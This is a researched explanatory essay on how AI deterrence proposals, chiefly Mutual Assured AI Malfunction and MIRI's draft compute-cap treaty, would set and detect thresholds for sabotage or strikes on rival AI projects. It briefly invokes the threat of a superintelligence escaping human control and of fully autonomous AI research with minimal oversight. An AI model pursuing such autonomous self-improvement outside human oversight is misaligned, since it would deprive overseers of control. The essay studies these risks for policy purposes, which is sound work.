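# Thresholds for sabotage or preventive attack in AI deterrence proposals

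## Deterring a rival's AI project by threatening to sabotage it

Deterrence means discouraging an opponent from an act by changing what it expects to happen if it goes ahead. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each held back from nuclear attack because each expected a devastating nuclear reply. Strategists call this standoff mutual assured destruction (MAD). Some strategists now propose that states use threats to keep one another from racing to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all intellectual tasks. A government that pushed its AI program too far could expect rivals to sabotage the program. Such a threat needs a threshold, an observable condition of the program at which rivals would act, and rivals must be able to tell when the program has reached it.

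The best-known version appeared in March 2025 in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper by Dan Hendrycks (director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then chief executive of the data company Scale AI). They named it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). People discussing the paper use "maiming" a project to mean any act intended to disable or slow it, from covert sabotage to a military strike.

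### The argument in three steps

Six months later, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restated the premises and answered critics. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Oscar Delaney recast the argument as a chain of three claims, with the United States as the leader in AI and China as the saboteur. He notes that the roles could be reversed, and that Russia may have more reason than China to attack because it has little hope of competing.

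The argument starts from governments' fear of a rival building superintelligence. A rival that kept control of it would have tireless superhuman scientists and engineers, who could develop new weapons faster than anyone else could counter them and might even find a way around other states' nuclear deterrents. If the rival lost control, the system would endanger every country, including the rival's allies. Other governments therefore have reason for alarm even if they don't know which would happen.

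Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a modest lead in AI could become overwhelming through an "intelligence recursion", which Hendrycks and Khoja define as "fully autonomous AI research and development", unlike today's AI-assisted research. Many AI systems would design the next generation of AI, which would then design its successor, with minimal human oversight. Delaney and Peter Wildeford had objected that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. The reply is that the country that started a recursion first could turn a lead of months into one its rivals could not match.

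There are decent reasons to doubt this first step. Delaney thinks that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable every nuclear weapon an adversary holds, and dozens of surviving warheads would be enough to deter. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, raises a doubt about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a less extreme technology that matches human performance on a wide variety of tasks. A state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, military power and influence, and CNAS expects that this could sometimes fail. But the premise requires only that rivals expect to lose their standing, whether or not they are right. Delaney thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that China will come to expect this. One reason he is not more confident is that many influential people in China do not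 believe current methods will scale to superintelligence, so China might not see the danger coming.

The next step in the argument is that rivals will disable the project. They have a motive, since no promise of peaceful use would reassure them. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that rivals also have the means. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centers too large and too hot to hide easily underground, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. Intelligence and cyber agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, so states would not need a new institution to do this.

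It is less certain that a government would order the attack. Delaney observes that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct conflict, and that AI infrastructure is so important to economic and military power that the victim could see a limited attack as the start of a larger one. A state that is behind could also take the easier option of stealing the leader's models and staying close behind. He puts the probability of this second step at about 60 percent, and counts it as met only if the attacks delay American AI development by at least six months.

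In the last step, the threatened government holds back. It should see little point in racing if it expects its project to end in sabotage or in a war over sabotage. In Delaney's version, the United States backs down rather than risk a third world war, perhaps in return for limits on China's own program. But it might instead decide that China is bluffing, or continue the project in hardened or dispersed facilities. He gives this step a probability of about 60 percent too.

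### A forecast and a recommendation

Delaney separates two conclusions that readers have often confused. Descriptive MAIM is the claim that states' threats of sabotage will prevent anyone from building superintelligence alone. Normative MAIM is the recommendation that states maintain this standoff and make it more stable, because it is the safest feasible route.

The descriptive claim is stronger in the paper than in the companion opinion piece. In the paper, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote that MAIM already describes the position of the AI powers. The opinion piece, TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, says MAIM becomes the default as nations recognize the possibility. If the paper's version is right, evidence of the deterrent effect should be visible now.

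Multiplying Delaney's three estimates (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6) gives about 25 percent for descriptive MAIM. He describes this as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by six months or more, which is slightly off. His second step already includes the six-month delay, so the chance of that delay is the product of the first two steps, or 42 percent. The 25 percent is better read as the chance that the delay happens and the United States also gives way. All three estimates are one analyst's judgment, and they are useful mainly for showing that a person can think each step more likely than not and still doubt that all three will happen.

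Delaney assesses the normative claim by comparing three futures: a MAIM standoff that ends in nuclear war, one that ends in a negotiated slowdown, and an American race that nobody interrupts. Whether MAIM or the race looks like the better gamble depends on how bad one thinks nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how one values a future that the United States shares with China. Someone who favors the race would harden everything against rivals, while a MAIM supporter would build data centers far from cities and forgo the highest grade of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see in and could intervene without killing many people.

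Hendrycks and Khoja want states to make the standoff more orderly by talking to rivals about red lines (thresholds that a state communicates along with a threat), avoiding hardening that rivals would find provocative, and eventually verifying each other's conduct. They answer critics who fear escalation by arguing that a race to superintelligence brings this danger with or without MAIM. This partly answers the claim that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't settle whether organizing the threats makes them safer. Barnett and Scher (2025) doubt that it does. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, they describe nearly the same arrangement, which they call "Threat of Sabotage". They accept that the threat alone might keep progress slow, but they rate the risk of war as high under this arrangement and low under the international halt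 they prefer. Their version also depends on a narrow range of security, in which projects are secure enough to keep models from terrorists but insecure enough for states to watch and sabotage one another's work.

### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rank MAIM's possible responses on an escalation ladder that a state can climb step by step, so MAIM does not commit a state to bombing at the first sign of a threat.

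Espionage is the bottom rung. It damages nothing, but every higher rung relies on the information it gathers. The second rung is covert sabotage, which degrades the project while the responsible state stays hidden. The third is overt cyberattack, which disrupts the project openly. The fourth is kinetic attack, meaning physical destruction, which the three authors regarded as probably unnecessary. The top rung is broader hostilities, in which a state threatens or attacks targets unrelated to AI.

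Delaney's own list leaves out espionage, adds the killing of researchers and extends to the use of nuclear weapons. He expects the acts to become much less likely as they become more severe. Jacob Stokes, lead author of the CNAS report, also puts kinetic attack last. Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* quotes him as saying it would "carry the most escalation risk".

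The ladder is partly a way of communicating. A state can use a mild disruption to warn a rival that it has come close to the limit, and Delaney thinks that starting on the low rungs would leave time to negotiate de-escalation. This is in some tension with secrecy. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM works without attribution, and fear of anonymous sabotage could discourage a project. But a rival will miss a particular government's warning about a particular activity if its engineers blame a software fault or the wrong country.

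An escalation ladder also needs a separate threshold for each step. A missile strike would require much stronger evidence than closer spying would, so a government needs to decide in advance what it would have to know before taking each step.

### Prevention, preemption and the cost of trying

Strategists call force preemptive when a state uses it against an attack it believes to be imminent, as when an enemy's army is massing at the border, and preventive when the threat may mature later. Writers on MAIM use the words loosely. The paper refers to "preventive sabotage" and the TIME piece to "preemptive sabotage". Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as preemption, but they compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear program, which was prevention by the usual definitions. They justify the label by arguing that powerful states would see a rival's sole possession of superintelligence as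 an imminent threat to their existence.

Under the definitions used here, most sabotage of a rival's AI project would be preventive, because the dangerous system would not exist yet. This makes the threshold harder to set than for preemption, where preparations for an attack provide a natural trigger. A government could defend acting preventively years before the danger matures or only days before.

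Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail, while deterrence by punishment threatens harm that outweighs the gains. MAIM is mostly denial, because the threat is that the racing state will lose its project. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the research organization RAND, and colleagues, who argue that a state loses its program whether it halts the program itself or rivals destroy it, so it has little reason not to try.

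Simple algebra illustrates the objection. Let *V* be the value a government puts on sole superintelligence, *p* the chance that its project survives sabotage, and *c* the extra cost of trying rather than stopping. Under denial alone, the government races whenever *pV* is greater than *c*. If *V* is 100, *p* is 0.1 and *c* is 2, the expected gain is 10 and the cost is 2, so the project is worth attempting even though it will probably fail. If successful sabotage also brings a punishment *K*, the government races only if *pV* is greater than *c* + (1 − *p*)*K*. With *K* at 20, the right-hand side is 20, so the government holds back. The numbers are illustrative, but they show that denial must be either very reliable or backed by other costs.

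Hendrycks and Khoja answer, in effect, that *c* is larger than the objection assumes. A state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centers, leaving less for research. Threats tied to the riskiest methods could also steer it toward safer ones, and a refusal to negotiate would confirm its intentions and justify stronger measures. That last point reintroduces punishment, as does the top rung of the ladder. The TIME piece explicitly says that a destabilizing project should "provoke retaliation".

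### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

MAIM is only partly comparable to MAD, which its name echoes. It threatens action before the danger matures, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore reject criticism that judges MAIM by MAD's requirements, such as forces that can survive a first strike and still hit back. They also set MAIM a more limited goal than MAD's, hoping it will hold off destabilizing projects for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

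Because of this change in timing, a maiming attack could still succeed by stopping the project, whereas deterrence has already failed if a state has to carry out a nuclear threat. But AI progress is not as unmistakable as a nuclear strike. Delaney notes that there is no definite point at which a project becomes dangerous enough to attack, and that a leader could add computing capacity in steps too small to prompt a response. A nuclear power with protected forces can also wait for certainty before it responds, while a state watching an AI project may lose its chance to act if it waits.

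In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth borrows an image from the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling, in which two adversaries stand in a room full of gasoline, each holding matches. Neither can credibly threaten to burn them both, but each can raise the risk of an accidental fire. Kluth applies the image to the AI race in general, but it also suits MAIM rather well, because a rival might misread acts on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder.

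### An earlier proposal, and the position of governments

The idea of attacking data centers predates MAIM. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an essay for TIME, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) called for a worldwide shutdown of large AI training runs and a limit, lowered over time, on the computing power anyone may use. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of graphics processors, the chips that train AI models, he wanted the signatories to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Vice covered the essay under the headline *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*.

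Yudkowsky wanted to enforce a ban on everyone, including governments and militaries, and rejected any framing of the issue as a contest between nations. MAIM assumes such a contest and allows AI development to continue as long as nobody makes a bid for sole control. Yudkowsky's threshold was therefore different from MAIM's. It was a physical object that intelligence agencies could look for without judging how capable the AI inside had become.

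No government appears to have publicly adopted a doctrine of sabotaging rival AI projects as of October 2026, though secret plans may exist. The closest proposal in Washington comes from the think tank CNAS, which recommended in August 2026 that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. A response in Chinese state media, Global Times' *Military strikes on China’s data centers*, called such talk indistinguishable from terrorism and warned that the ideas could later become official policy, which implies that they had not yet done so. The White House has since set up a Super Intelligence Force. According to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*, its first meeting created committees on reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement, and a presidential advisory council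 will study the risks. The article does not list sabotage of foreign projects among the topics.

The CNAS exercise would first have to define when a state would act and what evidence it would need. Hendrycks and Khoja reject "AGI" as a threshold because the term means too little to shape a rival's expectations, and they propose intelligence recursion instead. According to Azernews, Stokes wants American agencies to determine what intelligence findings would justify increasingly aggressive measures.

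## What a usable threshold requires and what the schemes assume can be detected

A government that means to stop a rival's AI project in time needs an indicator it can observe and a level of that indicator at which it will act. To deter the project as well, it has to let the rival know roughly where that level is. People often use "red line" for all three, so they can easily overlook that a government could announce a clear threshold and be unable to tell when a rival has crossed it.

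### Indicators, thresholds and red lines

An indicator is something observable that is evidence for or against a dangerous project. Suppose one state is spying on another's largest AI laboratory and can estimate the share of experiments that AI systems design and run without human approval. If the share is rising, the laboratory is more likely to be approaching an intelligence recursion, but the watching government still has to decide how to respond.

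A threshold is the value of an indicator, or the combination of indicators, at which the government would intervene. In this made-up case, officials might decide to begin covert sabotage once the share has stayed above 90 percent for a month. They could keep that decision secret, but if they tell the rival and attach a threat, the threshold becomes a red line. The public version may be vaguer than the private one. For instance, officials might say only that they will not tolerate fully autonomous AI research.

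A secret threshold can trigger an attack, but it does little to deter a specific activity, because the rival doesn't know what to avoid. A red line without a threshold leaves officials arguing about what "fully autonomous" means during a crisis. If spies can't estimate the share, the 90 percent figure is useless, however carefully officials chose it.

### Conditions for a line that can deter

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drew up a checklist for deterrence in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). It owes much to *Understanding Deterrence* by Michael Mazarr, who also co-wrote the RAND critique of MAIM. Deterrence succeeds, on this account, if:

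1. the rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line;
2. the deterring state can monitor the line;
3. it can communicate the line clearly;
4. it is credibly able to carry out its threat;
5. it is credibly willing to do so;
6. the threatened cost exceeds what the rival could gain on balance;
7. the rival responds to costs and benefits.

The first three conditions concern the line itself, and conditions 4 to 7 concern the threat and the rival's calculations. Abecassis thinks MAIM's main weakness is that it has no line that meets the first three. He illustrates the framework with American efforts to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, a helpful comparison because the line there is fairly good.

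A threshold is of little use if the rival can reach the danger without crossing it. American policy implies a threshold at the start of a large-scale attack on Taiwan, and China cannot invade without crossing it. Intelligence recursion meets this condition less well. Hendrycks has called it "the most credible path to a superintelligence", which leaves room for other paths. A laboratory could also keep people nominally in charge of each experiment and get most of the extra speed without ever conducting fully autonomous research. Abecassis expects AI's usefulness to AI researchers to grow smoothly. Smooth growth makes salami slicing easier, in which a state advances in steps too small for any one to justify a response.

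Monitoring is also easier in the Taiwan case, because satellites can photograph an invasion force's ships and troops. A data center may look the same from outside whether a person or a program chose the next experiment. Abecassis points out that even the developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and that they can extend its abilities after training. A foreign government has to judge all this from a distance, partly by spying on engineers and interpreting their opinions.

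Communicating the line is probably the easiest of the three. The MAIM paper's general phrase, "destabilizing AI projects", gives a rival little idea of where to stop. Intelligence recursion is a clearer line, although two governments could still disagree about how much human supervision is enough. The Taiwan line is also somewhat ambiguous, but Beijing still understands what kind of act would risk an American response.

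A line used to trigger sabotage must meet two more requirements. One is that it leaves time to act. Barnett and Scher define breakout time as the time a country needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. Rivals have to detect the advance and respond within that time. Abecassis objects that waiting until a rival deploys systems capable of recursion means waiting about as long as possible.

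A usable threshold must also be one that innocent activity very rarely crosses, because a false alarm could lead to an unprovoked attack. Even a low error rate could produce several false alarms. The Washington Times (2025) describes a report by the intelligence company Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project that covered 207 AI data centers in China. A test that wrongly flagged 2 percent of them would flag about four, even if China had no dangerous project.

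These requirements conflict, because moving the line earlier leaves more time to respond but catches more harmless work. Abecassis accepts that tradeoff and would draw the line at advanced chip fabrication or at the concentration of computing power in data centers. Crossing the line would itself be forbidden, so a government could enforce it without judging the rival's intent. But this would also delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. MAIM is meant to let states keep those benefits and stop only the destabilizing projects, so it needs a line that separates the two, which is much harder to monitor.

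### What MAIM assumes a state can see

MAIM, as proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), assumes that a state can learn that a rival's project exists, where it runs, what it is for and how far it has got, all before the project is complete. The paper does not list these as assumptions, but its argument depends on each of them.

The assumption that data centers can be located is the best supported. The three authors write that satellite imagery can easily reveal undeclared data centers, and that rivals would readily observe a government superintelligence project in the desert. The Strider report partly supports this. According to The Washington Times, it gave the addresses, operational status and computing capacity of the Chinese centers, and the investigators also described a facility about 30 yards underwater. If private researchers can compile this,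 intelligence agencies can presumably do better. But this visibility may not last. Barnett and Scher think it is probably high now because frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips. If a state could reach a dangerous capability with a little further training of an existing model, its rivals might get no early warning.

A data center's location does not show whether it is being used to try to build superintelligence. To detect such a project and track its progress, the MAIM proposal relies mainly on espionage. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that spying on most AI companies would take only one "zero-day", a flaw unknown to the manufacturer, in Slack or the iPhone. They also suggest collecting information on the professional activities of a developer's scientists. These methods seem plausible ways to gain access. But spies who can read a company's messages may still not know how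 close its research is to success, especially if the company's own staff disagree about that.

The proposal relies on inspection mainly to determine a project's purpose. The threat of sabotage is meant to give states leverage to demand inspections, so that nobody sabotages a data center that merely serves consumers. The underwater facility shows why purpose is hard to determine. It supported AI assistants that could handle roughly 7,000 conversations per second, and Strider reported that the main organizations behind it had military and government ties. Neither fact shows whether anyone is training a dangerous model there. The proposal suggests that AI inspectors might one day examine a facility's code on site and report only whether the facility is creating new destabilizing models, but it describes this idea as speculative.

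Abecassis finds the reasoning about inspection circular. A state is supposed to obtain inspection by threatening to attack if its rival crosses a line, but it cannot monitor the line without inspection. He thinks the only way out would be to threaten things with no clear connection to dangerous AI, and states would have reason to resist such threats as blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a more gradual process, in which states begin with the espionage and sabotage they can already carry out, and the discomfort of that standoff persuades them to accept verification. This avoids strict circularity, but states would have to rely on espionage alone in the early period, when their thresholds are untested.

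Timing makes every other assumption more demanding. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a state seeking a monopoly must assume that rivals will disable its project "before it nears completion". The rivals therefore have to distinguish a half-finished project from one that is nearly done. An article for West Point's Modern War Institute compares this with the first Soviet atomic test, which British and American aircraft confirmed by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. Some senior American officials still refused to believe it until they saw corroborating intelligence. The article argues that a first superintelligence would leave no equivalent of those particles, and that neither power is likely to know when a recursive loop has properly begun. If anything, the comparison understates the difficulty for MAIM, because the filters detected a bomb that already worked, while a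 saboteur needs evidence about a system that does not exist yet.

The MAIM proposal classifies surveillance of rival AI projects as a "wicked problem", an open-ended one that technical fixes will not solve. But the only measure of progress it proposes for deterrence is the number of critical software flaws that could be used to maim a major AI project. This measures the means of attack but not the attacker's ability to monitor rival projects. Under the proposal, a state can also expect sabotage if "*any* rival believes" its project poses an unacceptable risk. If so, the threshold that matters in practice is that of the most frightened rival capable of acting, which may well have the worst information.

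### Four reasons to expect a poor view

Jason Ross Arnold brought these doubts together in a critique, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published in August 2025 by AI Frontiers, where Hendrycks is editor-in-chief. Arnold thinks MAIM could work if its supporters fixed the way states are supposed to observe each other, and he gives four reasons why it would fail at present.

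He first argues that the available proxies are weak. Governments can count chips and data centers and estimate computing power, but these may not show how close a project is to superintelligence. Progress could also come from new algorithms, new model architectures or ways of learning from less data, none of which would appear in satellite images. An American agency might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when China was actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Or the agency might miss a new architecture that mattered far more than the chips. Hendrycks and colleagues cite analyses in which computing power correlates at over 95 percent with performance on standard benchmarks, which makes it a good guide to how most models perform. But a saboteur needs to identify the exceptional project that gets further than its hardware would suggest.

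Arnold also expects progress to come in bursts, so that a laboratory could make a breakthrough and deploy it before rivals understood what had happened. Governments that feared this could attack on thin evidence, because by the time they had more it might be too late. This objection depends heavily on how fast a recursion would be. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it.

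Dispersed development also makes detection harder. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, with more in Europe, and many of them spread their work over several sites. An agency that watches the leading company closely could still be surprised by the fourth or fifth. The MAIM proposal suggests AI-assisted verification once development is less centralized, but Arnold objects that states may need such tools before they exist. He is probably right about the number of laboratories. But as long as frontier training requires enormous clusters of chips, there should be fewer sites that could host a dangerous project than there are research teams.

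Arnold's last point is that spying can provoke a rival. A state with enough access to judge a competitor's progress could also steal its methods, and the competitor would have no good way to tell which the spies intended. Botched spying missions caused dangerous moments in the Cold War, even though the superpowers tacitly tolerated some espionage. With superintelligence at stake, each government would have strong reasons to tighten secrecy and perhaps to spread false information about its progress. MAIM depends on states spying on each other and tolerating being spied on, and he doubts they would tolerate it.

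### The surprise at DeepSeek-R1

Arnold's main example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on January 20, 2025. According to FDD's *‘AI’s Sputnik Moment’* (2025), DeepSeek said that R1 compared well with leading Western models on key benchmarks and had needed a fraction of the money and computing power. Nvidia's share price fell by nearly 17 percent. The White House press secretary called the release a "wake-up call to the American AI industry" and said that the National Security Council was reviewing its implications.

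There is good evidence that R1 surprised American policymakers, but the claim of an intelligence failure is inferred from that surprise. Arnold writes that R1 shocked the technology industry and "possibly even" American intelligence. He quotes an opinion article, The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, which reports that senior policymakers in both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise and takes this as a sign that the agencies had not warned them. The article also cautions that classification makes it difficult to know what the agencies knew, and it mentions reports that some Pentagon employees were using DeepSeek's chatbot as early as the fall of 2024. In The Cipher Brief's *China's DeepSeek Breakthrough and What It Means for National Security*, Chip Usher, who directs intelligence work at the Special Competitive Studies Project,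 said he would "hazard a guess" that the agencies had not identified DeepSeek as close to a breakthrough, but that he had not seen the current intelligence.

Katrina Mulligan, who works on OpenAI's relations with military and intelligence officials, gave a more specific account at a conference in June 2025. She said that before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, her team told senior officials it believed OpenAI was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek appeared five months later. The Washington Times quotes her as calling this a "jarring moment" for the company, its competitors and the government. OpenAI had estimated the timing correctly but had not expected the first laboratory to catch up to be Chinese. A government setting a threshold can similarly have a good idea of when a capability will spread and still be watching the wrong organization. The episode also suggests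 that officials relied at least partly on a company's own estimate of its lead.

About a week after DeepSeek released its model, Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, was still asking whether DeepSeek was "really as powerful as it says", according to Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025). Anyone could try that model, whereas a government judging an unfinished one from stolen messages would have much less evidence.

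R1 is good evidence that hardware is an imperfect proxy, if DeepSeek's claims about its computing power are roughly true. It is weaker evidence about a secret bid for superintelligence, because DeepSeek was not hiding. Chinese media had published glowing profiles of the company since 2023, covering its pursuit of human-level AI and its new offices, and the analysis firm SemiAnalysis had written about it several times. The Cipher Brief article argues that the agencies could have noticed more if they had not devoted most of their effort to traditional security threats. Some of the surprise therefore came from inattention, which a government can correct. A hidden project would get more attention but leave fewer public traces, and it is hard to say which effect would be larger.

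### Who can see whom

Arnold thinks China can monitor American AI development more easily than the United States can monitor China's, because security at American laboratories is lax and an open society restricts its own counterintelligence services. In January 2025, in his last days as national security adviser, Jake Sullivan told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI, unlike atomic weapons, is developing outside government and its system of security clearances.

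American officials have not closed the gap since then, judging by a House Intelligence Committee hearing in July 2026. Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, testified that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at "frontier model companies". H. R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said that counterintelligence had fallen far behind. The White House has directed agencies to help protect advanced AI but has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one it created for quantum research, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). The witnesses were arguing for more protection, and their testimony shows that American companies are attractive targets, but not how much Chinese intelligence has learned about the state of their research.

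Chinese laboratories are probably harder to penetrate. Arnold notes that the leading firms have close ties to a government that can require their help at any time, and that the state can watch people and organizations with few legal limits. Chinese firms partly offset this difficulty for the United States by increasingly publishing their models for download. Published models are good evidence of what a company could do some months ago, but they appear only after they are finished, and a company making a bid for superintelligence would presumably stop publishing.

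This imbalance helps MAIM in the scenario its analysts discuss most, where the United States is ahead and China threatens sabotage, because the state that needs to see the leader's progress has the better view. It would work against MAIM if China took the lead, since Washington would be setting thresholds for laboratories it could barely observe. The remedy that the witnesses recommended to Congress would narrow China's view of American projects. That is sensible protection against theft, but it could leave Beijing guessing about what it must know for MAIM to work. Hendrycks and colleagues partly anticipate this. They want American companies secure enough to stop terrorists and ideological insiders, but think that keeping out the most capable states would take years and mean losing much of the companies' foreign talent.

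### Whether poor visibility counts against MAIM

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the odds of conflict. They reply to Arnold, as they do to critics who fear escalation, that any race to superintelligence carries this danger, since states will fear a rival's hidden progress with or without a proposed deterrence scheme.

States need more accurate information for some policies than for others. A government that simply tries to keep pace with a rival can overestimate it and lose only money. If the government has promised to sabotage the rival at a certain point, the same overestimate could start a conflict.

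A better argument for MAIM is that deterrence depends on what the racing state believes its rivals can detect. A government that suspects it has spies in its laboratories may hold back even if there are none. But if rivals cannot tell a restrained program from a reckless one, a government that complies cannot count on restraint to protect its data centers and has less reason to exercise it.

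## Thresholds based on chips and computing power

Training a frontier AI model takes thousands of specialized chips, and a government can count a rival's chips more easily than it can judge what the rival's next model will be able to do. Some proposals would therefore base the threshold on the physical inputs to AI. These could be the factories that make AI chips, the number of chips in one place, or the total computation in a training run. Developers measure that total in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic operations that a chip performs.

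A chip factory is conspicuous, and a state needs one long before it can train a dangerous model on its own chips. The total FLOP used in training is more closely related to what a model can do, but outside states can't see it and have to estimate it from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. Under optimistic assumptions about efficiency, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform about 8.5×10²⁵ operations in 100 days. This is an upper limit on the training total, because the chips might be used for something other than training.

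### The case for an early line

Abecassis, who favors early thresholds, points out that developers can get closer to automated AI research without trying to. A new model that is better at programming is probably also better at helping to build AI, so a threshold based on the dangerous ability would have to cover a lot of ordinary progress anyway.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would prefer to limit what models can do. Even developers can't reliably predict a model's capabilities, so the proposal uses computation as a proxy because it can be defined and measured.

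The supply chain also makes an early line more practical. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90 percent of the market for fabricating the most advanced ones, and only ASML makes a critical type of lithography machine. China is developing its own supply chain, but a state would struggle to copy the existing one in secret. If governments dismantled both the chips and the factories, a country seeking to build superintelligence might need a decade or more to replace them, giving others plenty of time to intervene. A country that already has data centers full of chips could move much faster.

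Smaller clusters of chips are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think it is easy to find a data center with 100,000 chips and probably fairly easy to find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be hard to find. These are their own judgments rather than test results.

### MIRI's draft agreement

Yudkowsky's 2023 essay had already called for a worldwide ceiling on computing power. That November, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) put a similar idea into treaty form, borrowing principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. MIRI's draft of November 2025 is the work of Scher and colleagues, who regard its numbers as best guesses for negotiators to revise. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a technical body would administer these limits:

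| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with advance notice, approved techniques and the consent of American and Chinese inspectors |
| Training run below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval or monitoring |
| Cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips | Allowed only in a declared and monitored facility |

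Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a hobbyist is unlikely to exceed the cluster limit by accident. The limit also supports the rules on training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared cluster just within the limit could therefore train small models, but a prohibited run would take too long to be practical. The limit protects less against further training of an existing model, because the same chips could perform 10²³ operations in about 73 days.

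The proposed ceiling on training is low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling. The proposal would let people keep using those models. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model, and they consider setting the limit too high much worse than setting it too low.

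Governments would have 120 days to locate their larger clusters and move them into declared facilities. Inspectors would monitor new chips starting at fabrication, and a factory would have to stop making AI chips if they could not track its output. The coalition could also cap annual production, so that no country could stockpile chips and then withdraw.

The enforcement clause, Article XII, permits "Protective Actions" against any state, inside or outside the agreement, if there is credible evidence that it is pursuing superintelligence in breach of the limits or is about to do so. These can include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Force must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, states must first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. A state that attacks must publicly explain what it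 is targeting and what would make it stop, and the other parties promise not to retaliate against measured action.

A definition elsewhere in the draft makes this clause easier to invoke. Unauthorized AI development that breaks the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A state therefore needs evidence of a run's size but not of its purpose. Keeping an undeclared cluster is also a violation, but the assumption about purpose covers only the training limits, so if no training had been detected, a state that wanted to attack would apparently still need evidence of intent.

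Each party can decide for itself that the conditions for an attack exist. An Executive Council reviews the attack afterward, but it acts by consensus and its initial members are the United States and China, so either country could presumably block a finding against itself.

### Consumer clusters, cheap models and scattered chips

A threshold based on cluster size alone would treat a company with 10,000 H100s as a violator even if it used them only to answer consumers' questions, and a state that enforced the threshold would attack a harmless business. The MIRI draft allows large clusters if their owners declare them and inspectors can confirm how they are used. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than serving users does, which helps inspectors tell the two apart. If inspectors can't rule out prohibited training, the owner must switch the chips off.

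This solves much of the problem among countries that have signed, but the cluster remains dangerous if its owner breaks the rules, because ten thousand H100s could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in about 28 hours. A MAIM standoff has no declarations or inspectors, so a rival would learn little about the cluster's purpose from its size and would have to rely on espionage again.

A training limit fails in the opposite way if a developer gets a capable model from a small run. DeepSeek-R1 had already shown that hardware is an imperfect guide to capability. Distillation, in which a developer uses a larger model to help train a small one, can widen the gap between computing power and capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the computation. Developers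 typically count only the small model's training, so the FLOP total can greatly understate the computation used to produce it.

New designs can also suddenly reduce the computation required. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, reduced it by a factor of 7.2. Their draft would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more efficient to train, and it would let the head of the technical body tighten the limits for 30 days in an emergency. Inspectors could follow gradual progress through the medium-sized runs they monitor, but they might get no warning of a secret breakthrough. Scher and colleagues accept that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could work on an alternative to current methods. The research ban also gives up part of the advantage of counting chips, because governments would again have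 to find out what scientists are working on.

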